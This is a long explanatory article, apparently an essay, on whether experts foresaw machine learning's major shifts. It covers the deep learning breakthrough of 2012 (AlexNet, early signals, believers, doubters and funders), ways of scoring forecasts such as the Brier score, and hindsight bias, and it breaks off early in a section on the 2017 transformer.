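# Did experts foresee the major shifts in machine learning?

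## What it means to foresee a shift in machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Since 2012, researchers have changed their main way of building such systems several times. They moved to neural networks with many layers, then to a network design called the transformer, then to very large models trained on text. They then built chat assistants trained on people's preferences, and later models that reason at length before they answer.

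Each change redirected careers, money and hardware. Whether experts foresaw them is partly a historical question, but it also matters in practice to AI safety researchers, because a safety technique designed for one kind of system may not work on the next.

### Neural networks and benchmarks

A neural network consists of many small mathematical functions, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (weights), adds up the results and passes on an output. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. It takes in the brightness of every pixel and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9.

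Training starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on an image whose digit is known, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more probable. That direction is hard to work out for weights in the middle of the network. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised the standard solution, backpropagation, in 1986. The algorithm starts at the last layer and computes a gradient for each weight, an estimate of how the error would change if the weight rose a little. It then uses the chain rule from calculus to compute the gradients for the layer before, and repeats this step until it reaches the first layer. Each round changes the weights very little, so training repeats the whole process over thousands or even trillions of examples.

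Deep learning trains networks with many layers to learn their own features from data. Older methods needed people to supply the features. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) explains that someone had to turn a medical scan into terms such as "inflammation" before a program could use it. A deep network takes in raw images. Its early layers may learn to respond to lines and curves, which later layers combine into windows, doors or street signs.

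Researchers compare methods on benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark: a problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a measure of error, and a public ranking. In MNIST, a well-known early benchmark, the problem is to identify handwritten digits. The best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

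A benchmark score is the average error over the evaluation examples. It gives a fair estimate of the error on new examples of the same kind if the developers kept the evaluation data out of training, if the examples are independent draws from one population, and if there are enough of them. Concluding from the score that a method is better at vision in general requires further assumptions. Researchers often draw that conclusion, and most don't take a new algorithm seriously until it beats the best existing score. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), credits benchmarks with overcoming a stigma around deep learning. In his view, minds started to change only after striking results on ImageNet, a test that the community understood.

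### Paradigms and their disputed borders

The current use of the word "paradigm" comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn held that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", solving puzzles with theories and instruments they do not question. As results that don't fit accumulate, scientists lose confidence in their framework, and a rival may replace it during the crisis that follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* (2004) distinguishes two senses of the word in his work. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including its values and tools, while in the narrow sense it is a single admired piece of work that others imitate.

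Machine learning only partly fits this scheme. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) describe how researchers commit to a "model-type", such as neural networks or decision trees, extend it to new problems and blame failures on a shortage of data or computing power, much as Kuhn's scientists protect a theory. But a model-type is not itself a theory about the world. Dotan and Milli also argue that a winning type changes how researchers judge its rivals. After ImageNet, the field adopted deep learning and came to test methods with plentiful data and computing power, the conditions in which deep learning does best. A sceptic could therefore have assessed deep learning correctly by the tests of the day and still been wrong about where the field was going.

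A loose definition is enough for judging forecasts. A paradigm is the method most leading researchers build on at a given time, along with its usual data, hardware and tests. A paradigm shift occurs when researchers replace or greatly extend that method within a few years. Five changes since 2012 meet this definition.

| Period | Shift | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Deep neural networks | Networks that learn their own features displaced methods that needed people to design them. |
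| 2017 | The transformer | A new network design related all parts of an input to one another through "attention", without reading it step by step. |
| 2018–2022 | Large-scale language-model training | Developers built ever larger models by pretraining, a first and largest stage in which a model learns to predict text. |
| 2017–2022 | Assistants trained on human feedback | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trained models towards outputs that people prefer. |
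| 2024 | Reasoning models | Reinforcement learning taught language models to work through a problem at length before answering. |

Others divide the field's history differently. Dhar counts four paradigms over about sixty years: expert systems, machine learning, deep learning and "general intelligence", which rests on pretrained models. He treats the transformer as part of deep learning. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) separates paradigms of technique from paradigms of artefact, the kind of system people build. Under that division, the transformer is a technique and the chat assistant is at least partly a new artefact.

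People who lived through the changes disagree about them too. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 language researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Several described prompting, or steering a pretrained model with written instructions, as a paradigm shift. Most thought little of the work then being done on it. Some saw training ever larger models as a reliable recipe that anyone with the hardware could follow, while a minority saw it as exploration that produced real surprises. The number of successful forecasts depends on how shifts are counted. Someone who foresaw the power of scale gets credit once if pretraining and assistants are a single shift, and perhaps twice if they are separate.

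### What a forecast can get right

A forecast of a shift can be right about which approach will win, why it will work, when the shift will happen and what will follow, but few forecasts cover all four.

In an invented example, a neuroscientist predicts in 2009 that neural networks will beat every other method at recognising objects in photographs by 2015. She expects brain scientists to have mapped the visual cortex by then and engineers to copy its wiring. She adds that the result will interest hardly anyone outside photography. She is right about the direction and the date but wrong about the mechanism, because the networks that won in 2012 owed their success to a huge set of labelled images and to graphics chips fast enough to train on it. An investor who trusted her reasoning would have funded brain mapping and ignored the chips. She is also wrong about how much the result would matter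 outside photography.

A vague forecast such as "neural networks will matter one day" is weak because it gives a direction but no date, so it can never be late. A useful forecast has to come early enough to act on, which depends on the lead time, the time between when a signal appears and when the field generally accepts the shift.

### Where signals might come from

Individual forecasts are the most obvious evidence of foresight, but also the easiest to cherry-pick, since in a large field somebody has predicted almost anything. Surveys avoid that problem by recording majority views as well as unusual ones. But survey questions have to be written in advance, so they can't cover a method nobody has thought of yet.

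Funders probably tend to recognise a new paradigm after conferences and journals do. Bao, Lu and Li (2025) reach this conclusion in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, from a review of studies of grant-making. Review panels mark down novel proposals, and grant cycles are long. The evidence on peer review is less consistent. One researcher interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues said that anyone who tries to break the paradigm gets bad reviews, which are fatal to a career. Yet Bao and colleagues also cite research in which journal reviewers favoured novel manuscripts. A paper's rejection may therefore reflect resistance to a new idea or just the paper's weakness.

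Early benchmark results are more concrete, but benchmarks have their own bias. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that a narrow focus on accuracy favors deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with scale, and partly explains why several older methods faded around 2014. If they are right, a promising successor to deep learning could score poorly on current benchmarks for years.

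Insiders' decisions about their own careers and money seem to be better evidence of what they expected than their statements, because those decisions carried a risk. But people also take large risks for other reasons. Understanding AI describes how the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li spent more than two years assembling ImageNet after a mentor told her she had taken the idea too far. The chip maker Nvidia spent billions opening its graphics chips to scientific computing, and by the end of 2008 its share price had fallen by 70%. Deep learning later depended on both projects, yet neither Li nor Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had neural networks particularly in mind.

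When eminent researchers stay with their old topics, that is also weak evidence that they have considered a new method and rejected it. Bao and colleagues followed the careers of more than 5,000 machine-learning scientists over 20 years and found that the previously successful ones adapted to deep learning more slowly. Scientists who kept to their old topics published more, but their work was cited less after the shift. These findings are associations, and they come from one unusually fast-moving field.

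Any of these signals can also produce a false alarm by pointing to a shift that does not happen. Suppose there was excited talk at workshops about 80% of the methods that later led to a shift, and about 80% of those that did not. Hearing such talk about a method would then not change the odds that it will lead to a shift.

### Scoring probabilities

Where a forecaster gives a probability, there is a standard way to mark it. It comes from meteorology, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to announce something other than what they believed. The Brier score in its usual modern form is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

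Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 0.8 to an event that happened and 0.3 to one that did not would score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

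A forecaster minimizes her expected score under this rule by announcing the probability she believes. If she believes an event has probability p but announces q, her expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Her announcement doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. If she believes 70%, for example, her expected score is 0.21 when she announces 70% and 0.30 when she announces 100%.

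Brier added the squared gap for "rain" to the squared gap for "no rain", so his scale ran from 0 to 2 and his scores are twice the modern ones. In his example, ten forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Comparing forecasts with this baseline shows whether the forecaster knew more than how often it usually rains.

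The score can't be calculated when a researcher says only that neural networks look promising. It also doesn't take reasons into account, so the invented neuroscientist would have scored very well on a question about photographs and 2015.

### Hindsight and survivorship

Anyone looking back at these shifts is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was beforehand. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) described an event with four possible outcomes and told different groups of people that different outcomes had occurred. People rated the outcome they had heard about as more likely, whether or not the report was true. They also changed their minds about which facts in the description had been relevant. This second effect is a particular problem for a history of signals, because the historian has to pick out the relevant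 facts.

The replication record is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat the work, of which one succeeded, with 890 participants, and two failed. A later experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the effect. Participants put the actual outcome at about 61% under hindsight instructions and 50% under foresight instructions. Warnings may not help much. *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 follow-up by Fischhoff in which the bias persisted among people who knew about it and had been told to avoid it. The size of the effect is open to argument, but a simple precaution is to use documents written before the outcome and give later recollections less weight.

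Dated documents can still give a biased picture, because people choose which ones to read. Someone who knows that neural networks succeeded will look for early papers that praised them. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that made it through a selection.

Judging forecasters by a single correct call can make bad forecasters look good. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data from professional economic forecasters to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while those who overreact to signals predict them often and are sometimes right. The professional data were three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*.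 According to Warwick Business School's summary, *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the experts with big wins against the consensus were the worst over the long run. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang extends the warning to people who correctly predict a disruptive technology, though the study did not test such forecasts.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Out of 100 new methods, two will take over the field. A pundit picks 40 at random and declares that they are certain to succeed and the other 60 are certain to fail. The pundit has about a 64% chance of naming at least one winner, and a good chance of being remembered for it. A cautious colleague who gives every method a 2% chance has no striking success to be remembered for. Yet the colleague's expected Brier score is about 0.02, while the pundit's is 0.404,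 far worse than the 0.25 earned by giving every method a 50% chance. Only a record that includes the pundit's failed predictions would show this difference.

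## Deep learning before 2012

The first of the five shifts happened in computer vision, the branch of AI that tries to recognise what is in an image. In October 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto beat the next-best entry in the field's largest contest by about eleven percentage points. Most vision researchers had not expected this, and most changed their methods over the next year or two. A few people had expected something like it, though often for reasons that turned out to be partly wrong. The doubters had better evidence than the usual account suggests.

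### Hand-designed features

Before 2012, object-recognition programs usually had two main parts. The first used hand-designed rules to turn an image into a list of numbers, called features. The second, a classifier, learned from labelled examples which lists belonged to cats and which to cars.

Yann LeCun of New York University, who had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, broke this design into stages in his April 2010 slides, *Learning Deep Hierarchies of Visual Features*. The program first detected edges at different angles. SIFT, a popular method, summarised the edges in a small patch of the image as 128 numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorted the patches into a fixed set of typical kinds, and the program counted how many patches of each kind fell in each part of the picture. It passed these counts to a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with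 the widest gap between two classes. For example, a photograph of a bicycle might contain many curved patches in its lower half, and the SVM would learn that such counts usually meant "bicycle".

Only the SVM learned from the labels. If the edge summary discarded a detail that distinguishes a leopard from a jaguar, no number of labelled images could recover it. LeCun argued that the field already knew how to train good classifiers and that its next challenge was to learn the features as well.

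Before 2012, few researchers thought neural networks were the right approach. Timothy B. Lee, who wrote a history of deep learning for Understanding AI, took a computer science course at Princeton in the autumn of 2008. The lecture and textbook gave him the impression that neural networks had become a backwater. Many researchers had moved to support vector machines, which had a more elegant mathematical theory.

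### What AlexNet changed

The winning network of 2012 is called AlexNet, after its lead author, Alex Krizhevsky. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described how it was built. AlexNet passed the raw pixels of an image through eight layers, and backpropagation adjusted the weights of all eight together.

Five of AlexNet's eight layers were convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter marks where its pattern appears. Using the same weights everywhere lets a filter detect an edge in any part of the image and keeps the number of weights low. AlexNet's first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of 96 × 11 × 11 × 3 = 34,848 weights. Connecting each of the 150,528 input values separately to each of that layer's 290,400 outputs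 would have taken about 44 billion weights. After training, the first layer's filters responded to edges at various angles and to blobs of colour, much like the filters engineers had been designing by hand.

AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design LeCun had developed about twenty years earlier to read handwritten digits on cheques. Understanding AI compares it with a network he described in 1998, which had seven layers and 60,000 weights. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights, a thousand times as many.

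Training a network of that size required much faster computers. Graphics processors (GPUs), originally developed for video games, carry out many small calculations at once, and backpropagation splits easily into such calculations. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two Nvidia gaming cards. Training took five to six days, and the network went through all its examples about 90 times.

It also needed far more labelled images than vision researchers were used to. The contest used about 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, the collection that Fei-Fei Li's team had assembled. Of these, 1.2 million were for training and the rest for tuning and testing.

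Even 1.2 million labelled images were barely enough. A label that picks one category out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, so the labels supplied roughly 12 million bits to determine 60 million weights. With so little information per weight, a network tends to memorise its training examples, which is called overfitting. To reduce overfitting, Krizhevsky and his co-authors cropped and mirrored the images, which made the training set 2,048 times larger, although the copies were very similar. They also used dropout, a new technique that switched off each neuron in two of the layers with a probability of one half at every training step, so that no neuron could rely on particular others. They also replaced the neurons' usual S-shaped output function with a simpler one, max(0, x). In a smaller test network, this change cut the number of training steps needed to reach a given error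 by a factor of six.

The contest ranked entries by "top-5 error", the share of test images for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses.

| Year | Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner: SVMs on hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Winner: SVMs on hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Winner: AlexNet | 15.3% |
| 2012 | Second place: several classifiers on hand-designed features | 26.2% |

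The 15.3% error rate somewhat overstates how well the basic method performed, because it came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of about 15 million images. Five networks trained only on the contest's data reached 16.4% together, and one alone reached 18.2%. Even that single network beat the runner-up by eight points, whereas the winning error rate had fallen by only 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011.

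### Signals from 2006 to 2012

In the 1980s researchers found networks with many layers very hard to train, and many concluded that starting from random weights was hopeless. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh revived interest in deep networks by proposing a way around the problem, which they called a deep belief network. They trained it one layer at a time without labels, and each layer learned to model the patterns in the output of the layer below. They used labels only at the end, to adjust a network that already had sensible features. On the MNIST digits, it misclassified 1.25% of the test images, against 1.4% for an SVM.

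That was a small lead on an easy benchmark, and it gave outsiders little reason to expect a revolution in recognising photographs, but a small group built a research programme on it. By August 2007 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, were teaching deep models to students, according to the timetable of the University of Toronto's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School* (2007). Two years later Bengio (2009) published a 127-page survey, *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, from which outsiders could have learned what deep learning's proponents were planning.

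Deep learning's first commercially important results came in speech recognition. The standard program at the time used a statistical model called a Gaussian mixture to match short slices of sound to fragments of speech, and a second model to combine the fragments into words. In 2009 Hinton's group used Nvidia's graphics chips to train a neural network to do the matching, and the quality of the results surprised him. When he presented them at a conference, he later told a journalist, he advised a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards.

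The frustration of Li Deng, a speech researcher at Microsoft, seems to have helped bring deep learning into speech recognition. *Neuron Makers*, a popular history, describes him as tired of increasingly elaborate engineering that produced smaller and smaller gains. He invited Hinton to Microsoft in 2009, and the two organised a workshop on deep learning for speech at Whistler in Canada. In 2011 Microsoft researchers reported that a neural network had cut the word error rate on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. Both the network and the older system were trained on the same 309 hours of speech. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to match the network.

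In 2012 groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published their speech results in a joint paper. The networks had lowered the error rate on every task, though by very different amounts. On Google's voice input the error fell from 16.0% to 12.3%, and on broadcast news only from 18.8% to 17.5%. This was probably the best evidence available before AlexNet, because several organisations with products to sell had found the same result on different data. That autumn Microsoft's head of research, Richard Rashid, said the company's software had gone from getting one word in four or five wrong to one in seven or eight (Markoff, 2012, *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*). He called this the most dramatic change in accuracy since 1979.

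Dan Cireşan's results were harder for vision researchers to dismiss than the results in speech, because they were in vision. In 2010 he and his colleagues at a Swiss AI laboratory in Lugano trained a large but otherwise ordinary neural network on a graphics card, using labelled images alone, and got the error on MNIST down to 0.35%. They moved on to convolutional networks and began winning contests, for Chinese handwriting in May 2011 and for German traffic signs that August. Their program identified 99.46% of the traffic signs correctly, compared with 99.22% for the best of 32 human participants and 98.84% for the average participant. In 2012, before the ImageNet result, they also won contests in outlining nerve cells in brain tissue and in detecting dividing cells in images of breast cancer.

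Of the early signs, Cireşan's wins most resembled what happened next, because his team combined convolutional networks, graphics cards and labelled data. Krizhevsky and colleagues noted that their design was similar to his. But Cireşan's wins were on digits and traffic signs, which are flat, neatly framed and designed to be easy to read, and vision researchers tended to dismiss the smaller image collections as toys. It was reasonable to ask whether the same method would work on a photograph of a leopard half hidden in a tree.

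Conference programmes changed at about the same time. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) held four sessions on neural networks in 2011, and the blog that later ran *Deep Learning 2012* suggested that they were "making a comeback", while cautioning that it might be too early to call. The number of sessions was a better guide to the future than much of the research presented in them. Adam Coates and colleagues got surprisingly good results from single-layer networks, which made depth look less important. Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that some convolutional designs came close to the best scores with random weights, which made learning the features look less important too. Quoc Le and colleagues recommended an off-the-shelf optimiser over stochastic gradient descent, the training method AlexNet later used.

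### Believers and doubters

The oldest written forecasts about this shift are two bets, each for a fancy dinner, that Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik made on 14 March 1995. Jackel, who ran the Bell Labs department where LeCun worked, bet that by March 2000 people would understand, with clear conditions and bounds, why big neural networks trained on large databases work as well as they do. Vapnik, one of the inventors of the SVM, bet that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. LeCun signed as the witness.

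Both men lost. No such theory existed in 2000, and in 2005 companies were still using networks much like the old ones. LeCun's slides list several examples, including the cheque readers that banks had used since 1996 and handwriting software at Microsoft. The bets are good evidence because they had dates and fairly clear terms, as few statements from the period did. They also show that someone could correctly predict that a method would be used without correctly predicting when it would be understood. Jackel was right that the networks had a future but wrong that a theory would soon explain them. Neither man bet that neural networks would overtake all other methods.

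Shane Legg, a researcher at University College London who co-founded the AI company DeepMind the following year, came closer to that in December 2009. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his yearly review of his own predictions, Legg (2009) noted that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could perform about 10¹³ calculations a second. He had also read a paper in which weaker cards sped up the training of large deep belief networks about 100-fold. He guessed that within ten years one of several methods would do the job of the brain's cortex in an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human-level abilities. He listed deep belief networks first, then temporal graphical models, liquid computation and slow feature analysis.

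Legg's post deserves credit for connecting neural networks with graphics cards almost three years before AlexNet. He was less accurate in concluding that computing power was unlikely to remain an obstacle and that the main question was finding the right algorithms. In computer vision, nearly the opposite was true. The algorithm dated from the 1980s, but researchers had lacked the computing power and labelled images to show what it could do. Legg did not mention labelled data. His list was also broad enough that he could have claimed success if any of four quite different methods had worked.

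Legg put numbers on two other forecasts. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020. The record that year was a little under half of that, which is close for a forecast made ten years ahead. For AGI, he gave 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the average, and a 90% chance that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be so confident when Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, strongly disagreed. Legg answered that Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, was unlikely to help much. The AGI forecast is hard to judge because Legg set no test for "roughly human level" and predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived even after it had.

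Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher at Berkeley, made the most useful contribution among the doubters. Several years later, he recalled telling Hinton that he would have to produce results on the real-world image collections that vision researchers used, though he may have remembered the wording as better than it was. But the challenge was fair, because Malik said in advance what would change the sceptics' minds, and he likes to think it helped to inspire AlexNet.

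In late 2011 LeCun and his collaborators submitted a paper to CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, which rejected it. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, the reviewers objected that the system used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. LeCun protested to the organisers in an angry letter. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave this account of the rejection in a prologue they added to their AlexNet paper in 2017, after their own neural network approach had prevailed, and the reviewers may have had other reasons. If the account is accurate, a better score would not have answered the objection, because a network that learned its own features would still have offered little insight into design. Dotan and Milli found that this sort of judgement about what counts as good work changed along with the methods.

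Fei-Fei Li had noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied sets of images. Her earlier collection, Caltech-101, had about 9,000 images, while ImageNet was to have 14 million in nearly 22,000 categories. Colleagues questioned whether the algorithms of the day could benefit from so many. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," she said in 2024. The work also looked impossible at first, because she and her student Jia Deng calculated that sorting the images with undergraduate help would take more than 18 years. Hiring people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, cut that to two years.

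When Fei-Fei Li's team presented ImageNet at CVPR in 2009, the conference gave it a poster instead of a talk. Li then turned part of the dataset into a contest to attract attention. Eleven teams entered in 2010, and fewer in 2011. By then, she writes in her memoir, she was starting to wonder whether the critics had been right and ImageNet was too much for most algorithms. She had been right about the importance of data, but she reacted with disbelief when a neural network won in 2012, because she and most of her colleagues considered neural networks outdated.

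### What the doubters had right

The best evidence against neural networks came from LeCun, one of their strongest advocates. His 2010 slides include results on Caltech-101, a standard test of object recognition, with only 30 training images per category. A convolutional network trained on the labels alone recognised 29.0% of the objects, while SIFT features with an SVM reached 64.6%. LeCun wrote "OUCH!" beside the figures. After changing the network's design and using two stages of features, his group matched the SVM but did not beat it. Work on convolutional networks had by then been under way for more than twenty years.

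He was just as frank about the idea deep learning's supporters liked best, which was to learn features from unlabelled images first. On the same test, he reported that this "doesn't help much" and that random filters worked "amazingly well". Someone who read those slides in 2010 and stayed with hand-designed features made a sensible choice for the data then in use.

Researchers wrongly assumed that the comparison would come out the same with much more data. Thirty images in each of 101 categories provide 3,030 labels of about 6.7 bits each, or about 20,000 bits in total. The ImageNet contest supplied about 600 times as much label information. Hand-designed features leave few weights to learn, so they do well when examples are scarce, whereas a large network has many weights and needs many examples. In 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues likewise wrote that deep networks had disappointed in the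 1980s because they needed far more labelled data and computation than anyone had.

Before ImageNet there was no good way to check this for photographs. No deep network entered ImageNet's first two contests. SVMs won both and improved only slowly, which seemed to support the doubters. People could easily take these results as the limit for any method, though they only showed how well the usual methods worked on a large collection of images.

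Some researchers still had reasonable doubts after AlexNet's result. When Krizhevsky presented it in Florence in October 2012, LeCun called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Others asked whether success at labelling whole images would carry over to finding several objects within one, and whether other groups could reproduce the result. The training method also offered no guarantee of finding a good set of weights. Both sceptics and believers ran their own tests. Within a year or two, Ross Girshick and colleagues had adapted AlexNet to locate objects and set a record on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark that vision researchers already trusted, and the field quickly accepted the evidence.

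The winners also made a forecast that held up well. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that all their experiments suggested they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". That November, Hinton similarly told Markoff that the approach "scales beautifully" and that one only had to keep making it bigger and faster. By 2015 the error on ImageNet had fallen by a further factor of three, although new techniques and deeper networks also contributed.

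### Who paid for it

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a mostly publicly funded non-profit, was the earliest of deep learning's well-known backers. It had supported Hinton since 1987, and in 2004 about 15 scientists met in a Vancouver hotel to ask it for a new programme. Mel Silverman, who advised CIFAR on what to fund, was a physician by training, not a computer scientist, and judged the people more than the method. He later recalled that the room went quiet whenever Hinton spoke, and that he liked the group's ambition and willingness to risk ostracism.

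*Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) quotes the proposal's aim of finding out how the brain learns to see and building machines that learn "in ways similar to humans". The early members included Bengio, LeCun and Andrew Ng, and in 2005 the programme started a summer school with 28 places. Like the invented neuroscientist's forecast, the proposal was right about the direction but relied more on brain science than the result did. AlexNet's layered design goes back to studies of vision in cats and monkeys, but it won because of labelled data and fast chips.

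Some accounts put the programme's budget at about $10 million over ten years, and others at about 10 million Canadian dollars a year. The lower figure is much more plausible. ISED, Canada's federal industry department, put CIFAR's whole core budget at about $21 million a year in an evaluation covering a later period. Brain Canada's *Creating computers that work like the human brain* describes the programme as one of 14 at the institute. An equal share of the core budget would have been at most $1.5 million a year, whereas $10 million would have been nearly half of it. The programme therefore probably cost around $1 million a year, enough for meetings, students and a summer school.

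The usual story exaggerates CIFAR's role by making it almost the only funder of neural networks in those years. According to LeCun's slides, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, funded his team and seven others to make robots drive across unknown terrain using cameras. The project's first manager was Larry Jackel, who took part in the 1995 bets.

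Nvidia's shareholders were also funding deep learning, unknowingly and mostly reluctantly. In 2006 the company announced CUDA, the software that opened its graphics chips to scientific work. Its share price fell over the next two years, partly because of the financial crisis, when the whole American stock market lost more than a third of its value, but also because interest in CUDA was weak. Understanding AI reports that CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, and that board members worried about a hostile takeover. An investor who relied on the download figures would have sold during the years when neural-network researchers were discovering the chips.

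DARPA had funded neural networks in the late 1980s, and in April 2009 it announced a programme called Deep Learning. The Register's *DARPA AI will trawl petabytes of UAV vid for enemy cows* (2009) made fun of the plan but quoted its reasoning at length. DARPA argued that drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Existing "shallow" methods, such as SVMs, needed a large set of labelled pictures to learn to spot a horse, and would have to start almost from scratch to learn about cows. A deep system could form a concept of four-legged mammals from pictures "even without labels", and would then need only a few labelled examples to learn about cows.

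DARPA's first awards were small. Its list of research funding for the 2009 fiscal year includes $601,901 for Net-Scale Technologies, which had worked with LeCun on the driving robot, and $264,948 for Stanford University. In the same year, the agency put $51 million into a single contract for optical communications. More money followed after the programme formally began in 2010. Its lead researchers came from New York University, Stanford, Montreal, Berkeley and Pennsylvania State University. A paper it funded, on a network that could analyse both photographs and sentences, won an award at ICML in 2011.

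In 2009, three years before the field adopted deep learning, DARPA had picked the right method and many of the right people, but it was wrong about why the method would succeed. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on more than a million images and described the training as "purely supervised", meaning that every image came with a label. DARPA's *Deep Learning* (2020), a look back at the programme, still lists heavy use of labelled data and massive computing power among the drawbacks of the older, shallow systems, although AlexNet depended on both. Someone who took DARPA's argument literally in 2009 would have collected unlabelled video and seen little reason to pay people to label 14 million photographs.

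DARPA was right to expect that learning about some animals would give a system a head start on others, though the head start came from labelled images. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a slightly deeper network on all 22,000 ImageNet categories and then adjusted it to the contest's 1,000. Its error was 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for a network without the earlier training.

The believers shared DARPA's expectation, and had probably given the agency the idea. LeCun asked in his slides how to make use of unlabelled data. Even the AlexNet team wrote that they had skipped training on unlabelled data to keep their experiments simple, and that they expected it to help. Other funders came to share this hope. In December 2011 IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, asked for ideas on automatic machine learning (Computing Community Consortium, 2011; SAM Daily, 2011). IARPA complained that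 most data had no labels and named "Deep Belief Nets" among the possible answers.

Google ran the largest test of the idea in the summer of 2012, when Jeff Dean and Andrew Ng used a cluster of 16,000 processor cores to train a network that first learned features from unlabelled images. It then sorted 14 million ImageNet pictures into about 20,000 categories with an accuracy of 15.8%. That was 70% better than the previous best, and it attracted far more press attention than Cireşan's contests had. A few months later two students got the result that changed the field by training a network on a large set of labelled images with two gaming cards. Learning without human labels became central to AI only some years later, when developers began to train large language models on text.

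Large companies moved once the result was public. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company, DNNresearch, hoping that a technology firm would buy it to hire them. Google bought it for $44 million. The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?* dates the deal to March 2013, five months after the presentation in Florence. Google paid roughly four times as much for three researchers as CIFAR had probably spent on its entire programme in a decade.

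## The transformer in 2017

The second shift began in June 2017, when eight people working at Google posted a paper about a new kind of network for translating sentences, which they named the transformer. Other translation researchers saw its value within months. Over the next few years it also became the usual design for language models and for much work on images and sound. It is harder to tell how many people expected this wider use in 2017, and people close to the work still disagree about whether Google did.

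### Reading one word at a time

In 2016 the leading translation programs were recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN goes through a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary of it, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each word it computes a new state from the previous state and the new word:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the word at position t, hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous word, and f is a learned function that stays the same from word to word.

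This design makes training slow, because the computer can't work out the fiftieth state until it has finished the forty-ninth. A graphics chip that could do thousands of calculations at once sits idle much of the time. Developers can keep it busier by processing many sentences together, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, pointed out that memory limits how many they can process this way when the sequences are long.

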